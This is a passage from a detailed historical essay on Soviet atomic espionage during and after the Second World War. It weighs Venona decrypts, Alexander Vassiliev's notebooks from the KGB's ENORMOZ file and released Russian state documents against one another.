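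Kvasnikov reported on 16 December that David was willing to help and had already thought of doing so. Rosenberg said he knew nothing about the subject and wanted a KGB officer to question David in person. Kvasnikov asked whether the Centre agreed and whether it had any priority questions. He also reported that Oppenheimer and George Kistiakowsky, a chemist, were working at the camp, and asked whether Moscow had any information on the two professors. The question about Oppenheimer is striking because Kvasnikov was in charge of atomic espionage in New York, Oppenheimer was the director of Los Alamos, and the first test was seven months away.

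Greenglass came to New York on leave in January 1945. Kvasnikov's telegram of 8 January records that he had supplied a handwritten plan of the camp and facts about its work and staff. The camp's main task, by his account, was to make a mechanism that would serve as the detonator. The station seems to have heard about the explosives work on the bomb but had little idea how it fitted with the rest, although the 169 missing code groups may have contained a better explanation.

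Theodore Hall came to the KGB on his own initiative. The telegram of 12 November 1944 about him is legible except for one garbled code group and another that analysts couldn't identify. Sergei Kurnakov, a journalist who worked for the KGB, had visited Hall, a 19-year-old Harvard graduate in charge of a group at Los Alamos. Hall gave him a report on the camp and named its leading staff. He did so on the advice of his friend Saville Sax, who took another copy of the report to the Soviet consulate the next day.

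Hall had to return to New Mexico in two days, so Anatoly Yakovlev, the KGB officer who met Sax, had to "make a decision quickly". He and Apresyan authorised Kurnakov to arrange future contact. Nobody but Kurnakov had seen Hall. The station told Moscow afterwards, although in most other cases it asked first, even about buying a camera. On 23 January 1945 New York admitted that it still had no results from the background checks it had ordered on Hall and Sax a month earlier.

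The list of scientists in the telegram of 2 December probably came from Hall too. Its seventeen names include Niels Bohr, Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, but also a "Werner EISENBERG" and a "STRASSENMAN", who look very much like Werner Heisenberg and Fritz Strassmann, both of whom were in Germany. Either someone had mixed scientists on the American project with others in the field, or the station had misunderstood its source. The end of the telegram describes someone, apparently Sax, being passed from one party contact to another as he tried to hand over the material. Benson therefore attributes the list to Hall, an inference that is reasonable but unproven.

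By 13 December so much atomic work was passing through Gold that New York told the Centre it was risky to concentrate all the contacts on one courier. The station wanted to leave the Greenglasses with Rosenberg for the time being. The telegram also contained a proposal about FOGEL, by then called PERS, and a place called Camp 1, but only the two cover names survive between gaps. Over 160 groups are missing, including 51 immediately after Hall's cover name. If analysts had been able to read the telegram in full, it would probably have been the best single description of how the network was organised.

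### What the Centre wrote in 1945

The first readable atomic telegram from Moscow to New York, dated 20 February 1945, mostly assigns cover names. Albuquerque became SERNOVODSK and Knoxville became NOVOGORSK. Moscow also asked for a report on instructions it had sent on 12 October, but the text of those instructions is missing.

On 21 March Fitin sent Kvasnikov a list of overdue tasks. An agent called HURON was to go to Chicago, re-establish contact with someone called VEKSEL, and renew his acquaintance with another person working on ENORMOZ. Fitin also asked about RAMSAY and a well-known physicist who had emigrated from Russia. NSA has withheld two of the names. The cable is better evidence of tasking than of recruitment. Fitin named people and told an agent where to go, but the legible text does not establish that any of the people on the list had helped the KGB or knew that HURON was an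 agent.

In the telegram of 31 March, the Centre evaluated material from Fuchs and Hall. One of Fuchs's documents on FUNICULAR, probably the gaseous diffusion plant in Tennessee, contained "an interesting method of calculation" that would be used during design. The Centre found others, on the membrane that separated the isotopes, of substantial interest, but it still needed a plan of the plant. It considered a report by Hall of great interest, but the words describing the report's subject are mostly missing.

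Each document has a two-part number, and Benson thinks the first part gives the month. If he is right, the Centre was grading documents from May and July, presumably of 1944, eight to ten months after they arrived, so the New York station was running its agents without prompt technical advice. The remark about design implies that someone in the Soviet Union was by then designing equipment with access to the stolen documents.

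A further telegram on Fuchs's material, number 349, followed on 10 April. Benson could not find it in NSA's collection, but a translation exists. The Centre rated Fuchs's information on the bomb itself very highly and had further questions. The first was about fission by fast or slow neutrons, but the text breaks off before the question is complete. A bomb depends on fast neutrons, while the reactors of the time ran on slow ones. The telegram is one of the very few places in Venona where Moscow asks a question about physics.

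Kvasnikov's next readable atomic telegram, on 26 May, contains Hall's list of sites. According to Hall, Hanford made plutonium, Lawrence directed the production of uranium-235 at Berkeley, work at the Argonne laboratory in Chicago had almost stopped, and Montreal did theoretical research. He placed the main practical research at "the RESERVATION", under VEKSEL, and listed a camp near Carlsbad, New Mexico, for practical tests. Seven weeks later the Army set off the Trinity device about 150 miles north-west of Carlsbad. Hall also described four methods of making uranium-235. The FBI's Robert Lamphere concluded that the telegram was based on Hall's own summary and did not quote official documents, so it is evidence of what a well-placed young physicist had picked up.

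Benson suggests that VEKSEL was Oppenheimer, because the RESERVATION was probably Los Alamos. But in March the Centre had been sending HURON to Chicago to find VEKSEL, which does not fit Oppenheimer well. In either case, VEKSEL was New York's cover name for the head of a laboratory it was spying on, which does not make him a source.

On 5 July, eleven days before Trinity, the Centre sent New York an angry telegram about an incident involving a young physicist who worked with Hall. It believed the incident had compromised Hall, and it blamed Yakovlev's "completely unsatisfactory work" with the atomic agents. It told New York to telegraph immediately after every meeting with them and to look for safe flats near the camps. About 125 groups of the telegram are missing, and Benson could not establish what had happened in the incident. The Centre was tightening control but also taking more risk,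 since flats in New Mexico would have brought KGB people closer to Army security.

The last decrypted atomic telegram was sent from San Francisco on 27 November 1945. According to it, a Professor S. had written a book on atomic energy but was not allowed to print part of it. The book fully described a process, with a diagram, but did not give the quantity of uranium. A man whose identity is missing from the decrypted text was ready to supply that figure at any time. A KGB officer had given an agent called ERNEST permission to meet the professor's collaborators. The telegram was sent more than three months after Hiroshima, and it is unclear how much of the information was still secret.

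### The atomic cables by month

The table counts each telegram on atomic espionage once, even if it went out in several parts. It includes telegrams about the meetings, pay and cover names of the people involved, but not those about Rosenberg's other work.

| Month | KGB New York to Moscow | Moscow to KGB New York | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1941 | 0 | 0 | 1 (GRU, London to Moscow) |
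| June 1943 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| August 1943 | 1 | 0 | 1 (GRU, New York to Moscow) |
| February 1944 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| May 1944 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| June 1944 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| July 1944 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| August 1944 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| September 1944 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| October 1944 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| November 1944 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| December 1944 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| January 1945 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| February 1945 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| March 1945 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
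| April 1945 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| May 1945 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| July 1945 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| September 1945 | 0 | 0 | 1 (KGB, Moscow to London) |
| November 1945 | 0 | 0 | 1 (KGB, San Francisco to Moscow) |
| **Total** | **28** | **5** | **4** |

Other ways of counting give different totals. The first public release contained forty-nine translations, which NSA notes included messages about the Rosenbergs. Some of those messages have nothing to do with the bomb. Benson's numbered list skips a number, and his closing note says the evaluation of 31 March 1945 is missing, although he quotes it just before.

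The rise in 1944 largely follows the number of telegrams that analysts could read. But atomic telegrams also rose as a share of all translated telegrams from New York to Moscow, from 3 of 205 (1.5%) in 1943 to 22 of 418 (about 5%) in 1944. If the 1944 share had applied in 1943, analysts should have found about eleven, and the chance of finding three or fewer would have been under 1%, so the increase looks real. However, many of the 1944 telegrams count as atomic only because we know who the cover names were, and similar telegrams from 1943 may be unrecognised because their cover names are still unidentified. If we count only telegrams in which the word ENORMOZ is legible in Benson's quotations, there are 2 in 1943 and 9 in 1944, a difference that could easily be chance.

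The analysts' priorities may also have affected the numbers. On 29 September 1945 an Army intelligence officer asked Arlington Hall to process in full any traffic on atomic energy, and enclosed a list of common words to look for. Nobody there could yet read a KGB telegram, so the list was of little use at first. But the request suggests that analysts would later have given more attention to messages that showed any trace of the subject than to most others.

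### What never appears

The decrypted cables don't cover the beginning of the effort. In June 1943 a source was already selling material, and the project already seems to have had its cover name. Notes from KGB files, in the Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook No.1*, date reports of a uranium explosive to around December 1941, eighteen months before any readable KGB telegram on the subject.

Most of Moscow's orders are missing too. The readable atomic telegrams refer by number to about ten earlier messages from the Centre, including replies about Fuchs, the Greenglasses and the risk of relying on Gold, but none of these is among the translations. Only five telegrams from Moscow to New York survive, all from February to July 1945, when the American project was nearly finished. They show which documents the Centre valued and whom it wanted to reach at that stage, but not what it asked for in 1942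 or 1943, or whether its questions changed as Soviet scientists learned more.

The decrypts include two GRU telegrams about the bomb, one from each side of the Atlantic, and neither makes clear what any source handed over. The only telegram about the KGB's atomic espionage in Britain is the one praising TINA, which Moscow sent after the war had ended.

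## The KGB atomic file as copied in the Vassiliev notebooks

Some of Moscow's missing orders survive in notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a Russian journalist and former KGB officer, took from the KGB's file on ENORMOZ. The notes cover more than twenty messages about the bomb from the Centre to New York, compared with five in Venona, and about a dozen predate the earliest of those five. But nobody outside the Russian services can compare the notes with the file, so historians have to test them in other ways.

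### How Vassiliev came to take the notes

After the Soviet collapse, the Russian foreign intelligence service, the SVR, agreed to help the American publisher Crown with a series of books, each by a Western author and an active or retired KGB officer. *Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks* (Haynes and Klehr, 2009) describes how Vassiliev, who had left the KGB in 1990, joined the historian Allen Weinstein on a book about Soviet spying in the United States. From early 1994 to early 1996 he read files at the SVR's press office, with two officers in the room. He could not photocopy them but could copy as much as he liked by hand. Nobody checked what he wrote, and he took the filled notebooks home.

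Weinstein was not supposed to see these notes. Vassiliev wrote summaries for him that left out most sources' real names, and a committee of senior SVR officers reviewed them. The SVR also decided which files Vassiliev could see, and gave him many station files, some personal files and the first volume of the ENORMOZ file, which runs to the end of 1945. He had nothing from later volumes on the four years before the Soviet test.

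Crown ran into financial trouble and cancelled the contract in 1995, and the SVR lost interest in good publicity. After threats from communist officers in the service, Vassiliev left for London in 1996. He took the summaries on computer disks but left the notebooks with friends, because he feared a search at the airport. Weinstein used the summaries for *The Haunted Wood* (1999). The friends sent the notebooks to London by courier in 2001, and Haynes and Klehr learned of them in 2005. A year later, historians, archivists and intelligence professionals examined them at a private meeting and all agreed that they were genuine. In 2009 Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev published *Spies*, a book based on the notebooks, and Vassiliev gave the originals to the Library of Congress. The Wilson Center put scans, a Russian transcription and an English translation online.

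The notes fill 1,115 pages in eight notebooks and some loose sheets, and 38 of those pages cover the ENORMOZ volume. In the English edition, *Translation of original notes from KGB archival files by Alexander Vassiliev* (2007), the left margin gives the page number in the KGB file and the right margin has Vassiliev's own comments. He generally put copied text in quotation marks and condensed text in square brackets. The file's page numbers run from 25 to 518, and the notes include material from about 140 of those pages, little more than a quarter, sometimes only a sentence from a page. A subject missing from the notes may still be in the file.

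### The first orders, 1941 to 1943

The earliest atomic paper Vassiliev copied is a telegram from New York dated 24 November 1941. A doctor had heard from a friend, an assistant to the chemist Harold Urey, that Urey and two other professors, Bragg and Fowler, were in London working on an explosive of enormous power. They were reportedly trying to adjust its strength so that an aircraft could get 200 miles away before it went off. This was third-hand gossip, and it wrongly described Bragg and Fowler, who were British, as American. But the Centre guessed the substance was uranium-235 and asked London to check through John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the KGB. London confirmed on 17 December that Urey and a colleague had come over about uranium-235, but Cairncross could not find out more. Someone in Moscow evidently already knew enough about uranium to recognise it in a vague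 rumour.

The next lead came from Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia University. In the notes he is RAMSAY, a cover name in the cables that Benson guessed referred to Norman Ramsey. In March 1942 Hiskey told an acquaintance, a KGB courier with the cover name CHAP, that he was working on a "radio-active bomb". Vassiliev copied CHAP's report, written in English on 28 March, and a Moscow officer's summary of the telegram that New York sent on 1 April. CHAP reported that the scientists had got far enough to plan a test in a desert and that the Germans might be ready to use such a bomb. In the summary, the Americans were ready to test and the Germans already had the ability to use one. Either New York or the Moscow officer had strengthened the claims.

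The Centre answered on 5 April that the report was accurate but exaggerated what the Americans had achieved. It sent seven questions:

1. How did the Americans separate uranium-235, in the laboratory and the factory, and with what equipment?
2. What stage had research on a uranium bomb reached?
3. Who was working on the bomb's casing, and where?
4. How would the bomb be detonated?
5. How did workers protect themselves from radioactivity during production?
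6. What was known about German work, and in what way was it ahead?
7. How far had laboratory results moved into industry?

These are sensible questions from someone who understood the problem, though none of them concerns reactors or plutonium. They respond to one lead at one station, so they do not show how the bomb ranked among the KGB's interests. They also produced little. Hiskey had sworn CHAP to silence, and when they met again on 24 April, Hiskey offered CHAP a job on the project but did not talk about the bomb. In a letter of 8 May 1943, New York had only KVANT to report on under ENORMOZ. The lack of readable cables from 1942 therefore hides real interest in the bomb, but probably not a productive network in New York.

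The file also explains KVANT's odd behaviour in the cables. In April 1943 two KGB officers interviewed him at the consulate, where he refused to hand over his findings anywhere but in the Soviet Union. He then agreed to hand them over in person, but only to a diplomat called GRANDFATHER in the notes, presumably the ambassador. The Centre was slow to reply and GRANDFATHER was about to go home, so the station arranged for KVANT to see GRANDFATHER's deputy instead. On 1 July the Centre told New York to keep KVANT in America, get him a job on the project and tell him that his pay would depend on the importance of what he supplied. By November it thought him unreliable and interested only in money.

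On 28 November 1942 the Centre sent the head of the London station a more urgent order. He was to obtain more material on uranium immediately, because the "echelon", the KGB's word for the Soviet leadership, was interested and meant to take "a decision of national importance". Unlike the seven questions, this order connects the spying with a decision by the leadership. The Centre wanted to know the past year's experimental results, the military uses, and the state of construction of a plant, and it told the station chief to look for sources himself.

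Within a month, the KGB's London station had reported on ERIC, a Communist scientist at a Cambridge laboratory, named in the notes as Bertl Broda. He had already written a detailed account of British and American work on his own initiative. A KGB officer met him in a London Underground station on 24 January 1943. ERIC could read the American bulletins that his laboratory received under an exchange agreement, so the KGB could follow work in the United States from England.

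A KGB plan of 11 August 1943 contains the clearest statement of priority in the notes. The English translation makes ENORMOZ the "main priority" of the assistants to the station chiefs who handled scientific and technical intelligence in England and the United States. The Russian transcription, Vassiliev's *Yellow Notebook #1* (2008), is closer to "main work". The order applied to two people, Kvasnikov in New York and an officer in London with the cover name GLAN. It is good evidence that the bomb now came first in technical espionage in both countries. The copied passage doesn't mention political intelligence, so it doesn't show that the KGB ranked the bomb above it.

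### When Fitin wrote to Merkulov

In a memorandum to Merkulov, the head of the KGB, dated the same day as the plan, Fitin complained that the special uranium laboratory at the Soviet Academy of Sciences was taking far too long to organise itself and that espionage on the project was unsatisfactory, especially in the United States. He also objected that the KGB and the GRU were chasing the same few scientists, Oppenheimer among them, which wasted effort and could expose both agencies. He asked Merkulov to put the KGB in charge and have the GRU hand over its atomic agents.

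The memorandum is dated 1943, but it is on pages 192 and 193 of the file, between letters of 28 August and 7 September 1944. If Vassiliev miscopied the year, Fitin's complaints date from the summer of 1944 and the KGB's takeover came much later than the 1943 date implies. The Russian transcription also gives 1943, but Vassiliev made it from the same handwritten page, so it only rules out a translator's mistake.

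The file was not in strict order, however. CHAP's report of March 1942, for example, comes after a message of January 1943. The memorandum's contents also favour 1943. On 29 January 1944 the Centre briefed New York on Fuchs as an agent it had taken over from the GRU. In February 1944 two senior officers wrote that if the GRU had recruited Oppenheimer, his transfer to the KGB should be made official. By then the KGB seems to have won the argument that Fitin was still making in the memorandum. The Soviet government set up the laboratory early in 1943, so his complaint about its slow start makes more sense in August 1943 than in August 1944.

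So 1943 is probably right, though only the original file could settle the date. Someone may have put the memorandum with the later papers when the subject came up again. The leadership was certainly asking about uranium in the autumn of 1944. *Letter from Boris Merkulov* (Merkulov, 1944) is a report of 2 October to Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief, in response to an instruction of 29 September.

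### Two stations, one of them in disgrace

The February 1944 report, which Gaik Ovakimyan and an officer named Graur prepared for Merkulov, traced the effort against ENORMOZ to the end of 1941. It listed four people as involved: Fuchs, FOGEL, CHAP and ERIC. Only Fuchs, whom the GRU had recruited in England, and ERIC, who was still in England, were spies inside the project. CHAP was a courier whom American military intelligence distrusted, and the KGB wanted him only as a way to place someone else near Hiskey. FOGEL, by this account, was supplying information through Julius Rosenberg without knowing where it went, which the Russian idiom calls being used "in the dark".

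Ovakimyan and Graur wanted agents in Knoxville and five other towns in the region, and in the settlements around "Camp Y" near Santa Fe. The Centre therefore knew the rough location of both sites seven months before New York's first readable telegram about David Greenglass. The two men also wanted to approach Oppenheimer, for whom they had a cover name, a political profile and several possible go-betweens, including his brother.

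New York seems to have had little of this. When Kvasnikov asked that December what Moscow knew about Oppenheimer, the Centre replied on the 21st that it knew only that he worked at the camp and was in charge there. Either the Centre was keeping the rest from the station or the officer who answered had not looked at the report. A decrypted cable showing that New York did not know something is therefore a poor guide to what Moscow knew. But Moscow was also confused about the camp. In the same message it sent questions for Greenglass, including one about the work at "Los Alamos, 40 miles from Camp-2", although Camp 2 was Los Alamos.

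New York also got little technical guidance. On 22 March 1944, after Fuchs had handed over fifty pages, the station remarked that the GRU had apparently never directed him or told him what it thought of his material. Kvasnikov asked for an assessment of every item and any questions it raised, and in April Fuchs asked too. The only comment on his papers in that summer's notes is the Centre's complaint of 28 July about spelling mistakes in the retyped copies.

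The London station was doing much better. In March 1944 ERIC supplied an American design for an experimental reactor, which he said contained everything needed to build one. In August a colleague who was leaving for Canada lent him a key to the library that held the secret reports, and the KGB copied the key. ERIC could then call a meeting on any of three days a week by marking a page of the telephone directory in an agreed phone box. On 30 September the station reported that it had received every American report from the second batch that was available to ERIC.

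On 5 November 1944, Fitin approved a new plan that was openly scornful of the New York station. According to the plan, most of what the KGB knew about the American project came from the London station, although the Centre had repeatedly sent New York leads and even a "prepared agent" (Spartacus Educational's *Pavel Fitin* identifies him as Fuchs). New York had recruited only one agent of its own, FOGEL, who had limited access and still did not know whom he was helping. The plan also credited Fuchs to England, although he had been in America for almost a year.

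This verdict was out of date when Fitin signed it on 5 November. Theodore Hall had given Sergei Kurnakov his report on Los Alamos on 23 October, but New York did not telegraph the news until 11 November. Kurnakov's own account of the visit went by letter on 7 December, and Ovakimyan's comment on it is dated 14 February 1945. Moscow could therefore judge a station on information that was weeks old, or months old if the details came by post.

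The New York station was also dissatisfied with its atomic work. In a letter of 19 March 1945 it named five agents working on the problem, Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, FOGEL and someone called BIR, but admitted that they could not supply everything the country needed. It wanted, "as a minimum", as much good material as it already had on aviation and radar. Even the figure of five was generous, because FOGEL had just refused a job at Camp 1, apparently the Tennessee plant, which would have meant giving up his flat and the summer hotel he ran. BIR was supposed to have started work at Camp 1 in December, but on 9 February the Centre wrote that it had no agents there, and in August Fitin told Merkulov that repeated attempts to contact BIR had failed.

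### From the test to the freeze

The volume ran to the end of 1945, but the last dated order in the notes is from 27 October. The papers for that spring and summer contain some of the KGB's best results. Saville Sax visited Hall in New Mexico and brought back his notes, copied in milk onto a newspaper. Anatoly Yakovlev had trouble developing the writing and could not read every word, but he thought the material very valuable. In June Harry Gold returned with papers from Fuchs and Greenglass, including the bomb's design. All three Los Alamos sources expected a test in July, and on 4 July Kvasnikov sent the Centre technical details and a test date of 10 July. In London an agent called TINA, a secretary at a metals research association, had supplied more than 35 reports.

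After that, the New York station went quiet. On 7 August, three weeks after Trinity and a day after Hiroshima, the Centre asked Kvasnikov whether he had heard anything about a test. Moscow learned the details of the Hiroshima explosion from an American general's press conference. On 18 August it expressed surprise at the station's complete silence, and on 25 August Kvasnikov explained that Hall had postponed a meeting, so the courier was still in New Mexico. He saw no point in telegraphing newspaper stories that TASS could send. The KGB had known the approximate date of the first test in advance, but its agents could not promptly report whether the bomb had worked.

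Two assessments of the New York station from that August differ sharply. On 28 August the Centre wrote to New York that the station had not understood how much the leadership cared about this work, had acquired new agents poorly and had not sent one new lead on ENORMOZ all year. But Fitin reported to Merkulov that New York had created a network in the most important centres of the project and that its agents supplied "extremely valuable information". The assessments could both be partly true, since a badly run station can have excellent sources. But the Centre was trying to get more out of New York, and Fitin was accounting to his superior for years of effort, so neither document is a neutral measure of the station's work. Nor is the angry plan of November 1944.

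In the same report, Fitin wrote that the American bomb had put ENORMOZ "at the forefront of our intelligence work". That autumn a Colonel Vasilevsky drafted a plan for new technical stations in San Francisco, Canada, France and Germany. He admitted that the KGB had done no atomic work in the western United States since the start of 1944 because it lacked officers. Venona left unclear why San Francisco's 1944 telegrams have almost nothing on the bomb. Vasilevsky's admission shows that the station was not doing atomic work.

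Vasilevsky also complained that the Academy's laboratory held up to 3,000 pages of KGB material that it had "barely" used. He wanted Beria to have the papers translated and to get the laboratory's leaders to provide full evaluations and a ranked list of their needs. This is hard to reconcile with Fitin's claim, a few weeks earlier, that the first British papers had been the starting point for organising Soviet atomic work. Vasilevsky was asking for more staff, including five scientists, so he had reason to describe a backlog. But he is unlikely to have asked for a ranked list if his department already had a current one.

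By then the KGB was reducing contact with its sources. On 8 September the Centre warned New York and London that counter-intelligence in both countries was tightening its protection of atomic research, and told them to suspend meetings for two or three months. It made exceptions for Fuchs and Greenglass later that month. In October the FBI held HURON, a physicist working for the KGB, for three days on the pretext that he might have escaped from a mental institution. On 27 October Moscow ordered New York to break off contact temporarily with Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Rosenberg and Gold. The KGB had cut itself off from its most valuable American sources when the leadership's demand for atomic secrets was at its highest.

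### Setting the notes beside Venona

Some of these papers are also in Venona, so the two versions can be compared. One is the telegram about Greenglass from mid-December 1944, translated in Wilson Center's *Venona New York KGB 1944*:

| Subject | Venona translation | Notes from the ENORMOZ file |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Sent on 16 December; dated 15 December inside | 15 December |
| Greenglass's answer | Willing, and had already thought about it | The same |
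| Security at the camp | Efforts to keep information from the Russians annoyed "progressive" workers | The same |
| Next sentence | 17 groups unrecoverable | Greenglass knew people who thought the Soviet Union, as the main ally, should be told about the work |
| Rosenberg's request | A KGB officer should question Greenglass | The same |
| Two professors | "Oppenheim" and Kistiakowsky; Kvasnikov asks what Moscow knows about them | "Oppenheimer" and Kistiakowsky; no question |

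In the notes, the gap is filled by a sentence that makes sense and is about the right length, with 18 Russian words for 17 missing code groups. The match is only rough because the wording elsewhere is not identical. The missing question about the professors is in a second copy that Vassiliev made from Greenglass's personal file, where he instead left out the passage about a questionnaire. He seems to have omitted what didn't interest him at the time.

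The Venona decrypt of the 15 June 1944 telegram about Fuchs and Vassiliev's notes on it contain the same news, although the notes omit the number of the report Fuchs handed over, MSN-12. In Venona, the Americans object to a separation plant in Britain, but the English translation of the notes says the British "had built a large plant", which they never did during the war. The Russian transcription has only a word for "construction", with nothing to show that it was finished. A historian who used only the English translation would attribute the translator's serious mistake to Fuchs or the KGB.

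The notes also explain the incident behind the Centre's angry telegram of July 1945 about Hall, which Benson could not explain. Hall's room-mate at Los Alamos, also a physicist, had said he would tell the Soviets about the project if he could. Hall hinted that he himself had already done something of the kind. The room-mate became frightened, took back what he had said and moved out two weeks later. The notes date the Centre's telegram to 4 July, a day before the Venona date, and leave out the instruction to look for safe flats near the camps.

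These agreements make it very unlikely that Vassiliev invented the file. He was still taking notes when NSA published its first atomic translations in July 1995, so he could in principle have copied the readable parts from them, though not the passages missing from them. But the comparison cannot show that the SVR gave him everything in the volume, because its officers had the original telegrams and could have removed papers without leaving any sign in Venona.

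Vassiliev's notes on this volume are far from complete. They omit Kvasnikov's telegram of 9 February 1944 on Gold's first meeting with Fuchs, the telegram of 16 June about FOGEL's two secret plans, and the December list of scientists. Either the KGB had filed these elsewhere or Vassiliev passed over them. The number of telegrams in his notes is therefore a poor measure of the KGB's effort, because it partly reflects what interested him.

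### The critics and the reply

Defenders of Alger Hiss have written much of the criticism of the notebooks. *Alexander Vassiliev*, an essay on a website devoted to Hiss's case, calls them an important but somewhat unreliable source. It argues that Vassiliev was not a trained researcher and often copied only what caught his eye, as an extract or a summary, and that the translation has errors. The missing telegrams and the British plant bear out both complaints. The Russian historian Svetlana Chervonnaya makes a more serious charge, that his notes on a KGB document of April 1942, Vitaly Pavlov's "Orientation", distorted its meaning and misled historians who trusted them. If she is right, a condensed passage can be wrong as well as incomplete, which is a reason to rely more on the notes in quotation marks than on those in brackets.

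The same essay recounts a libel case that Vassiliev lost. John Lowenthal, a lawyer who defended Hiss, had written that Vassiliev, if honest, would admit that he had never seen Hiss's name in connection with work for Soviet intelligence. Vassiliev sued the publisher, Frank Cass, in London, and in 2003 the jury found that Lowenthal's statement was fair comment, which protected his right to express that view. The jury did not find that Vassiliev had forged or miscopied anything, and the case did not concern the ENORMOZ file.

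Some Russian officials have also contradicted the notebooks on Hiss. *Interpreting Russian Files*, on the same website, cites General Dmitry Volkogonov, who oversaw the Soviet intelligence archives and wrote in 1992 that Hiss had never been an agent. Volkogonov later conceded that he had not seen every document. The dispute has little bearing on the orders about uranium, many of which fit cables that American codebreakers read independently.

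More broadly, the historian Amy Knight (2000) warned readers to be more careful with books based on material from the KGB and its successors, because the organisation had a long record of forgery. She was writing before the notebooks came out, but her warning also applies to them, since the SVR chose Vassiliev's files and wanted good publicity. The ENORMOZ notes would have been a strange way to get it, though, because they are full of missed meetings, bad typing, rivalry with the GRU and reprimands. The SVR could protect itself more easily by keeping the later volumes closed.

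Haynes and Klehr reply that the notes agree with material from archives that were still closed when Vassiliev was working. They point to Venona cables that appear in the notes with the unreadable parts filled in, and to cover names that American investigators never identified but that the notes attach to real people whose lives fit the details in the cables. They concede that Vassiliev sometimes forgot to close a quotation, miscopied a word or could not remember what a cryptic phrase meant, but they consider these errors minor. Haynes and Klehr are Vassiliev's co-authors and organised the meeting that endorsed the notebooks, so they are not impartial. Their argument from cover names is still strong, because other historians can check it. Their claim that no forger could have invented such details is weaker, since a forger with access to the real files would not have needed to invent much.

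The notebooks count in Oppenheimer's favour but do not clear him. History News Network's *Historians' Muted Response to the Vassiliev Papers Is Surprising* complains that reviewers went back to old quarrels about McCarthyism and neglected the new evidence, but it goes too far in saying that the notes exonerate him. As late as October 1945 the KGB was still looking for a way to approach him, which would make little sense if he had been working for it all along. However, the KGB believed that the GRU had been pursuing him since June 1942, and Vassiliev never saw the GRU's files, so his notes cannot rule out that the GRU had recruited him.

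## Soviet state documents and the memoirs of intelligence officers

The SVR began to release atomic papers two years before Vassiliev opened his first file. Early in 1992 Anatoly Yatskov, a retired KGB officer who had worked in New York under the name Yakovlev, brought an article of his own and copies of wartime documents from the service's archive to *Voprosy istorii estestvoznaniia i tekhniki*, a Moscow journal on the history of science. The journal printed them in its third issue that year, in a collection edited by Visgin (1992), *On the Origins of the Soviet Atomic Project*. Officials then tried to recall the issue.

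The journal's 38-page collection was only a small part of what the service had released. The physicist Roald Sagdeev heard from Igor Golovin, a former deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, that historians had received about 300 documents from 1942 to 1949. Sagdeev (1993), in *Atomic Espionage and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, adds that the service never released the names of informers who were still unknown.

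The veterans wanted credit. Yatskov had received one Order of the Red Banner for his work, while Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, and Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, were each named Hero of Socialist Labour three times. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) suggests that the service also hoped to repair its reputation after the failed coup of August 1991.

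The issue was recalled because two of the documents described the design of the American plutonium bomb. Accounts differ on who raised the alarm. In one, the American historian David Holloway saw the issue and suggested showing the documents to Khariton. In Sagdeev's, Golovin saw the proofs and telephoned Khariton himself. Sagdeev believed that the authorities had kept the issue out of circulation, but the Nuclear Weapon Archive page reports complete copies at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at every other university checked that took the journal. Sagdeev was well connected and wrote within about a year of the events, but he was wrong on this easily checked point.

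One of the two documents gives the expected test date as around 10 July 1945, which matches Vassiliev's notes on Kvasnikov's message of 4 July. According to a handwritten line, it was prepared for an oral briefing of Kurchatov, so the KGB meant the warning to reach the scientists as well as its own chiefs. The matching dates are reassuring, but both texts come from the same archive.

### The official series

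In February 1995 President Boris Yeltsin ordered an official collection of papers on the Soviet atomic project up to 1954. His press office promised an "objective picture" but did not make clear whether the collection would include all the documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Orders Publication of Atomic Bomb Papers* (1995). The collection, *Atomnyi proekt SSSR: Dokumenty i materialy* ("The USSR Atomic Project: Documents and Materials"), appeared in twelve books between 1998 and 2010. Zhang's *The Role of Intelligence in the Creation of the First Samples of Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (2023) lists all twelve and uses them to trace how intelligence reports moved through the Soviet government.

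The general editor of the series, L. D. Ryabev, came from the nuclear industry. *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb* (Goncharov and Ryabev, 2001) gives his affiliation as Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. Intelligence veterans supplied the papers of 1992, and the two groups had been arguing in public about who deserved the credit. In Khariton and Smirnov's *The Khariton version*, the bomb designers reject the claim that spies, rather than physicists, made the first Soviet bomb. Sagdeev records widely differing estimates of how much the espionage helped. The physicist Lev Artsimovich thought American data had saved about a year, a state television programme of November 1992 put the saving at two years or more, and Andrei Sakharov said the only secret was that a bomb could be made at all.

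This rivalry is useful to historians because the editors of the series printed a great deal of intelligence material despite having no obvious reason to exaggerate what the spies had done. But both groups worked for the Russian state and shared an interest in protecting sources and telling a flattering story.

The SVR continues to release documents that may well be genuine, but it chooses them to suit an occasion. *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (TASS, 2025) reports that it gave some to the Kurchatov Institute in 2019 and more to Rosatom in October 2025, for the nuclear industry's eightieth anniversary. A book of declassified documents, Guskov and Dolgushin's *Operatsiia Enormoz* (2025), marked a hundred years of scientific espionage. In November 2026 a Russian television channel showed a documentary, "Operation Enormoz", made with the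 SVR's help. *Prokopenko Reveals Details of a Film about One of the USSR's Most Secret Operations* (Ushakova, 2026) reports that the film draws on unpublished documents and on interviews that the film-maker recorded with participants over almost thirty years. At the premiere the SVR's director, Sergey Naryshkin, warned that Russia would stop at nothing if it faced a fatal threat (Vesti, *SVR*, 2026).

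### What the government committed

The decrees are the most useful of the published state papers because officials wrote them to get things done by a certain date. On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee, the small wartime cabinet under Stalin, issued order 2352 on uranium, which is online under the mistaken title *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942). The committee told the Soviet Academy of Sciences to resume its work on nuclear fission and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible, but nobody had yet decided to build anything.

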